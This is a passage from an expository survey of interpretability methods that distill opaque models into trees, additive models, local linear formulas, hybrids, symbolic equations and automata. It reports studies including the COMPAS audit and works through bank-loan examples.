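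Bastani and colleagues measured how consistent the extracted trees were by extracting ten from the diabetes forest and counting how many corresponding nodes had exactly the same test. With 2,000 samples per split, an average of 52% of nodes matched, against 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, work out how many invented inputs are enough. They score a split by the Gini index, which measures how mixed the outputs are on either side of it. Let Δ be the gap between the scores of the best split and a rival, and let σ be how much a single input's contribution to that gap typically varies. The best split will probably win again on a fresh sample if

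n > 2z²σ² / Δ²

where n is the number of inputs and z depends on how much risk the analysts accept (1.28 for a 10% risk). The factor of 2 allows for chance in both the current sample and the repeat. If σ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.01, about 8,200 inputs are enough. If the gap is 0.001, the analysts need about 820,000. With more than two candidate splits, the method adds up the risks from all the rivals, and it keeps generating inputs until the total is low enough or it reaches a preset limit.

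In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues extracted a five-level tree 100 times from one random forest. They got the same structure every time only when they allowed up to a million inputs per node. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases whether the limit was ten thousand or a million, so measuring fidelity would not have revealed that the structure at the lower limit was partly due to chance.

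They then applied the method to an 88-question screening questionnaire for severe depression, which 836 people had answered. The extracted tree used at most five questions per person and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. With up to 500,000 invented respondents per split, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs.

How much this matters depends on the tree's purpose. If clinicians use the five-question tree instead of the forest, the tree is how they reach a result, even if chance affected the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the explanation has to be reproducible if clinicians use the tree to explain the forest.

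### What the proofs of stability cover

Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, their tree agrees as closely as desired with the one their algorithm would build from unlimited data, assuming no two splits are tied for best. In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) prove four theorems, one for each combination of feature and output type (numerical or categorical). Each shows that the chosen split converges to the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. The theorems assume a single best split, inputs drawn uniformly at random, and the usual search that chooses one split at a time.

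For a numerical feature that runs from a to b, Lu and Lee derive an approximate 95% interval for the best cut-off:

chosen cut-off ± 3(b − a) / (2(n − 1))

If debts range from 0% to 100% of income, a thousand inputs locate the cut-off to within about 0.15 percentage points. This is probably optimistic, because the proof averages out all the other features before drawing the sample, whereas in a real sample they vary and add noise to the comparison. The theorems also address only where to cut a given feature, while the larger changes in a tree come from switching to another feature.

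At each node, Lu and Lee's algorithm draws a fresh sample about 100 times, finds the best split each time, and keeps the most common one. In a simulation with nine splits, the same feature was selected every time for eight of them and 97% of the time for the other. Because this is slow, they use it only for the few splits near the top that people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below. On Boston house prices, the whole tree had a squared error of 14.9, compared with 10.9 for the forest it imitated and 24.9 for an ordinary tree. Some of that accuracy comes from the subtrees that people aren't expected to read.

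All these results are for a fixed opaque model. If the bank retrained its network on another year's applicants, even a perfectly stable extraction method could return a different tree. Using a different type of opaque model can also change the tree. On the Boston data, Lu and Lee also extracted a tree from a support vector machine. The support vector machine's squared error was 13.4, not far from the forest's. The three most important features in the forest's tree were the neighbourhood's social status, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the support vector machine's tree, crime replaced pollution. Lu and Lee regard both trees as valid and suggest choosing between them according to the user's interests. That seems reasonable for someone exploring the data, but someone who wants to know why a particular model valued a house as it did needs that model's tree.

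Stability is a problem for other surrogates too. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends the sample-size test to other kinds of student and concludes that very complex ones would need an impractical number of invented inputs. *φ-Table* (2025) refits surrogates with one coefficient per feature to resampled data. Fidelity was moderate for both California house prices and concrete strength, but the coefficients were stable for concrete and varied widely for house prices.

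Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers which find the provably best small tree for a dataset could be given an opaque model's outputs in place of the true labels. Such a solver can still return a different tree when the data sample changes, if two trees are nearly tied. For some models, including random forests, an algorithm can produce a single tree that is exactly equivalent to the model.

### One curve per feature

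Additive models avoid branching altogether. They compute a score as a sum:

score = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

Here h₀ is a constant and each h is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature. A loan officer can look up an applicant's age on one graph and debts on another, then add the contributions. Two additive models are also easy to compare, because subtracting one model's curve for age from the other's shows exactly how they differ on age.

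Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, use this property to audit scoring models that they cannot query. They need only data on people's features, scores and later outcomes. They fit one additive model to the scores and another to the outcomes, using the same people and features. Where the two models' curves differ by more than chance would explain, the scoring model may be rating some group as riskier or safer than its outcomes warrant.

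The two models must first be on the same scale. For example, the Chicago police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, but the real risk barely changed for scores below 350 and rose steeply above that. Tan and colleagues stretch and compress such scores to line up with the outcomes, keeping everyone in the same order.

They checked the method on two scores whose inputs were public. One was a formula for whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon that gives three points for a suspicious object and one point each for two other signs. The additive model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else, though this was an easy test because the formula is itself additive. The other was a Chicago police score, which the police said used eight of the 16 features in the data. The model fitted to the score gave weight only to those eight, and the features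 it ignored included race and sex. The model fitted to outcomes did give weight to the unused features, so the method had not ignored them merely because they were uninformative.

Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, the proprietary re-arrest score. The curves for the number of past offences nearly coincided. Those for age differed at the extremes, where people aged 18 and 19 had low scores but the highest real risk. Compared with the outcomes, scores were too high for African Americans and for women, and too low for white people and for men. The outcomes may also be biased by past discrimination. The data were thin in places, with only 3% of people aged 18 to 20.

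A bigger difficulty is that the additive model imitated COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. A random forest did no better, so the additive form was not the cause. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used features missing from their data. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the model of the score and the model of the outcome should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a weak positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and almost none for the other three scores they audited. The curve for race could therefore reflect something other than race, which is also Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model.

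### How an interaction misleads an additive surrogate

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A plain additive model has only one curve for each feature, so it has to average the different effects.

Suppose the bank's network gives each applicant a risk score and rejects anyone above 55. For employees, having a mortgage lowers the score by 20 points, perhaps because another lender has already checked their finances. For the self-employed, a mortgage raises the score by 20 points, because it is a fixed cost on an irregular income. Nine in ten applicants are employees, and half of each group has a mortgage. The last column shows the additive model that fits the network best.

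| Applicant | Share of applicants | Network's score | Additive surrogate's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee, no mortgage | 45% | 50 | 48 |
| Employee, mortgage | 45% | 30 | 32 |
| Self-employed, no mortgage | 5% | 60 | 78 |
| Self-employed, mortgage | 5% | 80 | 62 |

The surrogate gives a mortgage a single effect, the average 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 20 = −16. It reproduces 80% of the variance in the network's scores and makes the same decision as the network for every applicant. But everyone the bank rejects is self-employed, and for them the surrogate gives that effect the wrong sign. A rejected applicant with a mortgage would be told that the mortgage had helped, when it had added 20 points to their score.

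The usual remedy is to add a term for each pair of features that interact, which people can still read as a small table or heat map. In this example, one such term would make the surrogate exact. But forty features have 780 pairs, and pair terms cannot represent an interaction among three features. Tan and colleagues included pair terms in some of their models, and one of these showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later ones. This effect was much weaker in the lender's own score, perhaps because the lender was slow to update it.

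Interactions may also explain the odd COMPAS scores for teenagers. Tan and colleagues found strong interactions between being very young and features such as sex and the seriousness of the charge. If COMPAS models interactions poorly, it might have to lower the scores of all very young people to get some of them right.

Trees represent interactions naturally because each branch can have its own later tests. In the diabetes data, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008) but a modest negative one among those over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). A single curve for abdominal pain would probably have been almost flat, but the tree captured the effect in that subgroup.

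Tan and colleagues nevertheless chose additive models because it is not obvious how to compare two trees. Haldar, Saha and colleagues later found a way in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023). They grow one tree for two opaque models, choosing each split to suit both. The tree divides into two subtrees, one per model, when a further split would separate one model's outputs perfectly or there is nothing left to separate. People can then see the regions where the subtrees give different answers, such as "income below a certain level and more than two missed payments". The subtrees only approximate the models, so Haldar and colleagues add an optional step that refines the tree in these regions to match the models more closely.

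### Logic networks as students

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tested whether they could distill a neural network into a differentiable logic network, a more recent kind of student that combines features with logic gates. The first layer of the logic network turns each number into yes-or-no facts, such as whether a blood measurement exceeds a threshold. Each unit in the next layers combines two of these facts, or two earlier results, with an operation such as AND or OR. The last layer counts the true results assigned to each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest count.

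Gates that are strictly on or off cannot be trained in small steps, so during training each unit uses a weighted blend of possible operations and inputs. Training alternates between adjusting the operations and thresholds with the wiring fixed, and adjusting the wiring with the operations fixed. At the end, each unit keeps only its strongest operation and connections. The learning signal fades as it passes back through these layers, and Suh and Jha hoped that a teacher's soft labels would strengthen it.

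Suh and Jha used 20 tabular datasets and averaged accuracy over classes so that rare classes counted as much as common ones. The teachers averaged 85.5%, and logic networks trained without a teacher averaged 76.9%. They tried four versions of distillation, varying how they chose the temperature and the weight on the teacher, and whether they used the teacher in both phases of training or only one. The best version raised the logic networks' average by 0.9 points, about a tenth of the 8.6-point gap, and most of that came from a 15.6-point gain on a single dataset about liver disease. One version lowered the average by about half a point.

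Choosing the best of the four versions for each dataset gives an average gain of 2.9 points, about a third of the gap. This overstates the gain, because the choice is based on the test results. On a letter-recognition task, even the best version reached only 75.5%, against the teacher's 97.0%.

Suh and Jha report accuracy and size but not how often the student agrees with its teacher, so their results are evidence about replacing a neural network rather than explaining one. The students can be easy to follow. One that diagnoses hepatitis C uses four of the twelve measurements. For one patient it counted eight results for disease and seven for health, and a reader can trace each of the eight back to thresholds on three blood tests. Others are much larger. The largest distilled network for an eye-movement task needs 1,908 operations to classify an example, while the smallest one for diabetes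 needs 9.

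## Fitting simple models to single cases and regions

The bank's additive surrogate had the wrong sign on the mortgage effect for self-employed applicants because it used one mortgage effect for all applicants. If the analysts fit one linear formula to the employees and another to the self-employed, each formula reproduces the network's scores for its group exactly, and neither is more complicated than the original surrogate.

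Curves work the same way. No straight line fits Eshbaugh's test curve, y = x sin(x), which ranges from about −5 to 8 as x goes from 0 to 10. But the tangent at any point in that range stays within 0.06 of the curve for 0.1 on either side. The tangent's error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the neighbourhood cuts the worst error to about a quarter. However, someone has to choose the size of each neighbourhood, and readers get many formulas instead of the single account that a whole-model surrogate offers.

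### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

The best-known method for single cases is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It builds surrogates like the bank's single-case one, fitting a linear model g to the network's outputs f on variants of an application. The fit minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The sum runs over the variants z, and the weight w(z) shrinks as a variant gets further from the real application. The coefficients of g are the explanation, though the network still makes the decision.

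The explanation depends on how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose the network's risk score falls by one point per year of age up to 40 and rises by four points per year after that. For a 35-year-old applicant, the best-fitting line over ages 30 to 40 has a slope of −1, so being a year older appears to lower the risk score by a point. The best-fitting line over ages 20 to 50, counting every age equally, has a slope of about +0.3, so being older appears to raise it.

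Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, object that LIME has no clear guidelines for choosing the neighbourhood. They also cite work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in which LIME's explanations for two very similar cases differed greatly. In their own test, they used LIME to explain predictions about which of five illness categories a child belonged to. The average coefficients were almost identical for all five categories, so the coefficients could not show why a child was in one category rather than another.

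Some researchers respond by training the network so that simple local models fit it better. Others let the local model make the prediction.

### Local distillation

Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a new linear model for each case they want to predict. An opaque teacher model helps fit this linear student, but the student alone produces the prediction. The student is usually a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to exactly zero.

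In their running example, they predict the fuel economy of cars, in miles per gallon, from eight features such as weight and model year. They trained on 235 cars and tested on 157. The teacher was TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes the labelled rows of a new dataset as input and predicts labels for the unlabelled rows without further training.

The first step is to decide how much to trust the teacher. Craig and colleagues fit one lasso to all the training cars and compare its squared error with the teacher's, using cross-validation, which tests each model on cars held out of its training data. The ratio of the two errors is the teacher weight:

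μ = error of the global linear model / error of the teacher = 12.81 / 6.31 = 2.03

If μ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better than the global linear model, so the method stops and uses the global model for every case. This rule is cautious because a teacher that is no better overall might still be better for some kinds of car. Craig and colleagues tried to estimate where a teacher helps, but found the local estimates too variable to rely on.

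The second step defines "near". Two cars are near each other if the teacher predicts similar mileage for them, even if their features differ. The weight of training car j is

S_j = exp(−(t_j − t*)² / v), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

where t_j is the teacher's prediction for car j, t* is its prediction for the new car, and v is the variance of its predictions over the training set. Before rescaling, a car with the same predicted mileage as the new one has a weight of 1, a car one standard deviation away has 0.37, and a car two standard deviations away has 0.02. Each t_j comes from a run in which the teacher did not have that car's true mileage. An advantage of this definition is that it compares cars on a single number. Distances between full sets of features become less and less informative as the number of features grows.

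The weights also determine an effective sample size, n = 1 / Σ S_j², which would be 235 if every car had the same weight. In the example it ranged from 39 to 172, with a median of 141.

In the third step, the student minimises

Σ S_j (y_j − ŷ_j)² + (μ / √n) × (t* − ŷ*)² + the lasso penalty

where y_j is the true mileage of car j, ŷ_j is the student's prediction for it, and ŷ* is the student's prediction for the new car. The middle term treats the teacher's prediction as one extra observation, as if someone had measured the new car's mileage and found t*. This pseudo-observation pulls the student towards the teacher at the point that matters. For a typical car its weight is 2.03 / √141 = 0.17, compared with a total of 1 for all the real cars. With an effective sample of only 39, the weight rises to 0.33, so the teacher counts for more where there are fewer similar cars to learn from.

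On the test cars, the global linear model had a squared error of 10.81, the teacher 5.25 and the local models 5.59. These correspond to typical errors of about 3.3, 2.3 and 2.4 miles per gallon. The local models closed 94% of the gap in squared error between the global linear model and the teacher. In the local models, the number of cylinders helped to predict mileage among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient. The global model gave it a coefficient of zero.

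The method did nearly as well on other datasets. Craig and colleagues tested it on 17, each with between 159 and 4,177 cases and a numerical outcome, and split each one at random 20 times. With TabPFN as the teacher, local distillation beat the global lasso on all 17 and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage over the lasso, with a range of 72% to 104%. The median gap to the teacher in R² was 0.006, and the gap was below 0.02 on 14 datasets. Using the similarity weights and the pseudo-observation together usually worked better than using either alone.

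### Which coefficients to believe

A lasso can drop or add a feature after a tiny change in the data. To find out which features are fragile, Craig and colleagues refit each local model 100 times, adding random noise to the fitting problem each time, which has the same effect as adding noise to the weighted outcomes. They use as much noise as they can without raising the median prediction error by more than 5%, then count how often each feature keeps a non-zero coefficient.

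For one mid-range car, the local model predicted 23.7 miles per gallon, and the true figure was 23.9. Weight had the largest coefficient, −5.11 per standard deviation, and appeared in every refit. Horsepower appeared in only 70% of refits, so its coefficient of −0.17 is not very reliable.

The check matters more with thousands of features. Craig and colleagues also predicted the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours from 17,322 other genes. The local models slightly outperformed their teacher, with a squared error of 0.148 against 0.150, while the global lasso had 0.189. The median local model used 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them were selected in more than 90% of the refits. The median effective sample was 211 of the 321 training patients, but the smallest was 3, and a list of genes based on so few people is unreliable.

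Craig and colleagues also prove a limit on how much changing one training outcome can change a feature's selection probability. The limit shrinks as the noise or the effective sample grows. Both the proof and the refits hold the similarity weights fixed. This makes the refits quick to compute and keeps each model's neighbourhood the same, but a feature selected in every refit might still be dropped under a different definition of "near".

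One of their simulations shows how the definition can mislead. The true formula was

y = x₁ + x₂ + (2 + x₁ − x₂) × x₃

plus noise, so the effect of x₃ is 2 + x₁ − x₂. Take one case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, and another with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, both with x₃ = 0. In both cases y is 2, so an accurate teacher treats them as close neighbours. But the effect of x₃ is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. A local model fitted to both will average the two effects. Across the simulations, the fitted effects of x₁ and x₂ had correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with the true ones, while the correlation for x₃ was only 0.14 to 0.34.

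A bank could have the same problem. If its network gives two applicants the same risk score, one because of heavy debts and the other because of missed payments, local distillation treats them as neighbours and may explain both scores by a mix of debts and missed payments.

### When the student makes the prediction

Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to LIME, because the network makes its decision separately from LIME's simple model. In local distillation, the formula itself produces the prediction, so anyone can multiply the car's features by their coefficients, add the constant and get 23.7. But the coefficients are poor evidence about the teacher, since the student is trained mainly on true outcomes, with only one target value taken from the teacher's predictions.

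The teacher still has to run on every new case, because its predictions determine the weights and supply the pseudo-observation. A reader can check the final sum but cannot see why the teacher grouped this car with those others.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduce TICL³, which fits one linear model to a pretrained network's predictions on the whole dataset, then adds a local linear correction for each new case. It fits the correction to the 400 training cases whose internal representations in the network are most similar to the new case's. They point out that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction, because it may have influenced which training cases the method selected. Across 386 classification tests, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate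 than the pretrained network, and it beat CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, in 266 of them.

Eisenberg and colleagues' results are more favourable to LIME than its critics are. They compared LIME, applied to the pretrained network, with TICL³ on four artificial tasks where they knew which features produced each label. LIME identified those features better on all four, though only barely on one. On real data, LIME's explanations changed between neighbouring cases about as much as TICL³'s did. TICL³ took 27 milliseconds per case, compared with almost 15 seconds for LIME, and its coefficients, unlike LIME's, produce the prediction.

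### The linear regions of a ReLU network

Many neural networks are already made of linear pieces. Their hidden units often use a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Here is a network with two such units that computes a risk score from an applicant's debts (as a percentage of income) and years in their job:

score = 20 + max(0, debts − 40) + 4 × max(0, 5 − years)

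Each unit is on if its value is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed set of on units, the network is an affine map, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

| Debts | Years in job | Units on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 or less | 5 or more | neither | 20 |
| Over 40 | 5 or more | first | debts − 20 |
| 40 or less | Under 5 | second | 40 − 4 × years |
| Over 40 | Under 5 | both | debts − 4 × years |

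Within a region, the network computes exactly the affine map, so a linear explanation there has no error. Deeper networks work the same way but can have very many regions. For a network with 8 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 256 units, a known upper bound is on the order of 10³⁸. The true number may be far smaller, but a trained network can still have nearly one region per training case. A bank using such a network could give each applicant an exact formula that applied to almost nobody else.

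Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, group such regions into a manageable number of what they call regimes. They first distill the deep teacher into a network with a single wide hidden layer, which has far fewer regions. They record which hidden units are on for each training case and cluster cases with similar on-off patterns. Then they fit one linear model per regime, mostly to the true outcomes. If a regime has too few cases, they invent more and label them with the teacher. A prediction is a weighted average of the linear models' outputs, usually with nearly all the weight on one model.

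The table compares REALM with a single linear model and with the deep teacher. The first two rows give the typical error, so lower is better. The third gives the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | One linear model | REALM | Teacher | Share of gap closed | Regimes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly bike rentals | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 | 54% | 50 |
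| California house prices | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 | 70% | 150 |
| Type of forest | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 45% | 30 |

The linear models contribute much of this accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues replaced each one with its regime's average outcome, performance fell on all six of their datasets, three of which were image collections. More regimes did not always help. On bike rentals, 10 regimes gave an error of 134.7, and using 50 did not lower it.

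To explain why a case belongs to its regime in REALM, Cheng and colleagues train a second linear model, the explanatory gate, to predict the regime from the inputs. The gate recovered the regimes almost perfectly for bike rentals and forests, but its AUC was only 0.74 for house prices. In a variant, the gate itself assigns cases to regimes, so its explanation of each assignment is true by construction. After the linear models were refitted to these assignments, performance fell by at most 1.6%.

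REALM provides weaker evidence about the original network than the mathematics of affine regions might suggest. Its regimes come from the shallow network rather than the deep teacher, merging regions makes the linear fit approximate, and the linear models learn mostly from true outcomes. Cheng and colleagues report REALM's accuracy, but not how often it agrees with the teacher.

### Dividing the cases between two models

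A bank could also let a simple model decide the cases it handles well and leave the rest to the network. In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) define the transparency of such a hybrid as the share of cases that the interpretable model decides, from 0% for a black box alone to 100% for an interpretable model alone. Plotting accuracy against transparency gives a trade-off curve, from which an organisation can choose its preferred balance.

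In one version, a case that satisfies a rule gets that rule's answer, and any other case goes to the black box. Training selects short, accurate rules that cover many cases. It needs only the black box's outputs, so the black box's owner can keep it secret. Another version computes one linear score with two cut-offs. Cases above the upper cut-off get a yes, cases below the lower one get a no, and the black box decides those in between.

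Wang and Lin tested the hybrids on census data, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In one hybrid, two rules with a total of nine conditions classified 71.6% of cases. The hybrid as a whole was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. An ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves was also 85.0% accurate, and it classified every case without a black box. The hybrid's advantage was that its readable part was shorter than the tree.

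Rafique and colleagues extended the linear version to more than two classes. Each class has its own linear model, and the hybrid predicts the highest-scoring class only if its score beats every other by a set margin. Otherwise it uses the black box's prediction. On the survey of children's illnesses, the linear models handled 77.7% of cases, and the hybrid was 66.4% accurate, against 66.0% for the black box alone. The simple alternatives, three kinds of decision tree, were only 62% to 63% accurate.

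*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a black box with a rule list that puts the most accurate rules first. For each case, the user can accept the rule's prediction, which comes with a reason, or use the black box's prediction instead. One list predicts from a survey whether a child will become delinquent. The last column below shows how much overall accuracy a user loses by accepting all the rules down to that row.

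| Rule | Share answered so far | Rule's accuracy on its cases | Black box's accuracy on the same cases | Total accuracy lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.0 |
| Second | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 |
| Third | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 |

The first rule adds no loss. The fourth covers only 2.6% of the children but accounts for almost half of the total loss. Pan and colleagues train the list to maximise the area under this trade-off curve. With a random forest as the black box, their lists had a larger area under the curve than two kinds of separately trained rule list on seven of eight datasets, though often by less than 0.01.

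They also asked 154 people, mostly students of computer science or business, to choose between a rule and a black box, given the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% would accept a rule that was up to 4% less accurate, in relative terms. When the rule was 5% less accurate, about another 20% of participants switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate. These were answers to a questionnaire, and people might choose differently about their own loan or diagnosis.

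A hybrid can have high transparency and still explain only one kind of decision. Both rules in the census hybrid predict a low income, so every high-income prediction came from the black box. A bank's hybrid could likewise approve 70% of applicants with simple rules and leave every rejection to the network. Its transparency would be 70%, but no rejected applicant would get a reason. The linear version has a similar weakness because it sends borderline cases to the black box. A bank should therefore measure transparency separately for approvals and rejections before adopting a hybrid.

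### Many models and no single account

An auditor can check every path in a single decision tree for a test that uses age. Local distillation produces a new formula for each applicant, and nobody can inspect the formulas for people who haven't applied yet. REALM's models exist in advance, but for California house prices there are 150 linear models with 8 coefficients each, or 1,200 coefficients in all. The coefficient for a house's age is +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another, so whether age raises the price depends on the regime.

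Two similar applicants may also get different reasons. A slight change in a case can change which 400 training cases are nearest to it, and Eisenberg and colleagues warn that TICL³'s explanation can then shift substantially. When they removed the shared linear model from TICL³ and kept only the local fits, accuracy on ten datasets stayed at about 90%, but for 32% of cases every coefficient was zero. The local model then gave no reasons for its prediction, which was a weighted average of the network's predictions for similar cases.

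Local formulas are also unreliable for predicting what would happen if an input changed. Suppose an applicant's formula adds one point of risk for each percentage point of debt, and the applicant plans to reduce their debt by 20 percentage points. In local distillation, the teacher would predict a different risk for them after the change, which would change their neighbours and therefore the formula. The bank would have to rerun the whole procedure to find out whether the risk falls by 20 points.

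Grouping the local models can partly show how the opaque model behaves overall. Craig and colleagues clustered the coefficients for their 157 test cars, repeated this for each of the 100 noisy refits, and grouped the cars that most often fell in the same cluster. This produced three groups, ordered roughly from the least to the most efficient cars. Three short descriptions are much easier to read than 157 formulas, but each describes only its group's average, so explaining a single car still requires that car's own model.

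## Extracting formulas, automata and programs

Researchers who want a single explanation that covers every input, rather than many local formulas, sometimes use a symbolic student, which can be an equation, a diagram of states and transitions, or a computer program. Unlike a decision tree, which works from a fixed list of facts, a program with a loop can process an input of any length. An equation may also hold far outside the range of the training data. However, symbolic students are harder to find, because the number of possible equations or programs grows very quickly with their length.

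### Equations from a network with few messages

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It generates random expressions from operations such as +, ×, exp and log, keeps the ones that are short and accurate, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so the method is impractical for most large networks.

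In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) reduce the search for formulas by training a network made of small separate parts and fitting a formula to each part. If each of two formulas takes a billion tries to find, searching for them separately takes two billion tries, while searching for both together could mean considering up to a billion billion pairs.

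The model is a graph network, which suits systems of interacting objects such as planets. For each pair of objects, one part of the network computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages arriving at each object, and a second part turns the total into that object's acceleration. This matches the structure of Newton's laws, in which the forces on an object add up and dividing the total by its mass gives the acceleration.

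However, the messages need not resemble forces. If each message has room for 100 numbers, training can spread the information over all of them. Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried limiting each message to as many numbers as the space has dimensions, and separately tried keeping all 100 but adding a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The table shows how well combinations of the true force components predicted the main message numbers in two-dimensional simulations. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

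| Force | 100 numbers | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The penalty gave the most accurate predictions in most of the simulations, but for electric charges the messages learned with it were almost unrelated to the force.

To choose a formula for a message, Cranmer and colleagues look for the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. Suppose three candidates have complexities of 5, 7 and 12 and errors of 0.30, 0.03 and 0.028. Moving from the first to the second lowers the logarithm by 1.15 per unit, and moving from the second to the third lowers it by only 0.01, so the rule picks the second. For the springs, it picked

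message ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the straight-line distance. Ignoring the tiny constant and the difference between 1.36 and 1.37, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r. A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a force proportional to r − 1, whose horizontal and vertical components are (r − 1)Δx/r and (r − 1)Δy/r. The message is therefore the correct spring law, with the two components mixed in the proportions 0.60 and 1.36. The mixing does no harm, because the second part of the network can undo it after adding up the messages.

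The search sometimes failed to recover the right law, especially when the messages were not compact. A design that predicts the system's total energy instead of the forces recovered the right energy formula for electric charges.

### When the formula generalises better than the network

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict the density of matter around a halo from the properties of nearby halos. They trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos. The resulting formula adds up the masses of the neighbours, giving less weight to distant ones, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

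They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of halos, and the search found the same form of equation. These are the average errors:

| | Halos used for training | Denser halos left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate on the halos it had trained on, but its error more than doubled on the denser ones, while the formula's error barely rose. This is a single dataset from physics, where short laws often exist, and there is no similar reason to expect that a short equation governs loan defaults.

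The formula is more accurate than the network on dense halos, so it describes the network poorly there. By the error bound for numerical outputs, their predictions must differ by at least 0.142 − 0.089 = 0.053 on average. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the true densities, which makes it better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it.

*SymTorch* (2026) is a software tool for replacing parts of a network with formulas in this way. Users can then continue training the rest of the network to compensate for the formulas' errors. This may restore accuracy, but it also changes the parts of the original network that were not replaced.

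### Automata from questions and counterexamples

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time but has a fixed number of states, and a person can draw it as a diagram. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract an automaton from a recurrent network using Angluin's 1987 algorithm. The algorithm uses two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on a sequence and records its output. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which their outputs differ.

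Suppose a bank's network reads a customer's monthly payment history, where P is a payment and M is a missed one, and flags anyone who has ever missed two months in a row. The algorithm starts by querying the network on three histories, which are the empty one, P and M. The network flags none of them, so the algorithm first proposes a one-state automaton that never flags anyone. The equivalence query returns the counterexample MM.

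Adding an M to the empty history does not trigger a flag, but adding an M to the history M does. These two histories therefore need different states, even though the network flags neither. The algorithm then adds an M to other histories to see which ones behave alike. PM and MPM are not flagged, so P and MP belong with the empty history. MM is flagged and stays flagged after another P or M, so it needs a third state. After 11 membership queries the algorithm proposes this automaton, which is correct:

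| State | Next state after P | Next state after M | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: new customer, or paid last month | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2: missed last month | 1 | 3 | No |
| 3: missed two in a row at some point | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many sequences to compare. Weiss and colleagues build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions and treating each region as one state. They then look for sequences on which this automaton and the proposed one give different outputs, and run the network on any they find to see which automaton is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they divide one of its regions further and compare again. Every counterexample is genuine, but the two automata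 can match each other while both differ from the network, so the final automaton is not guaranteed to match the network.

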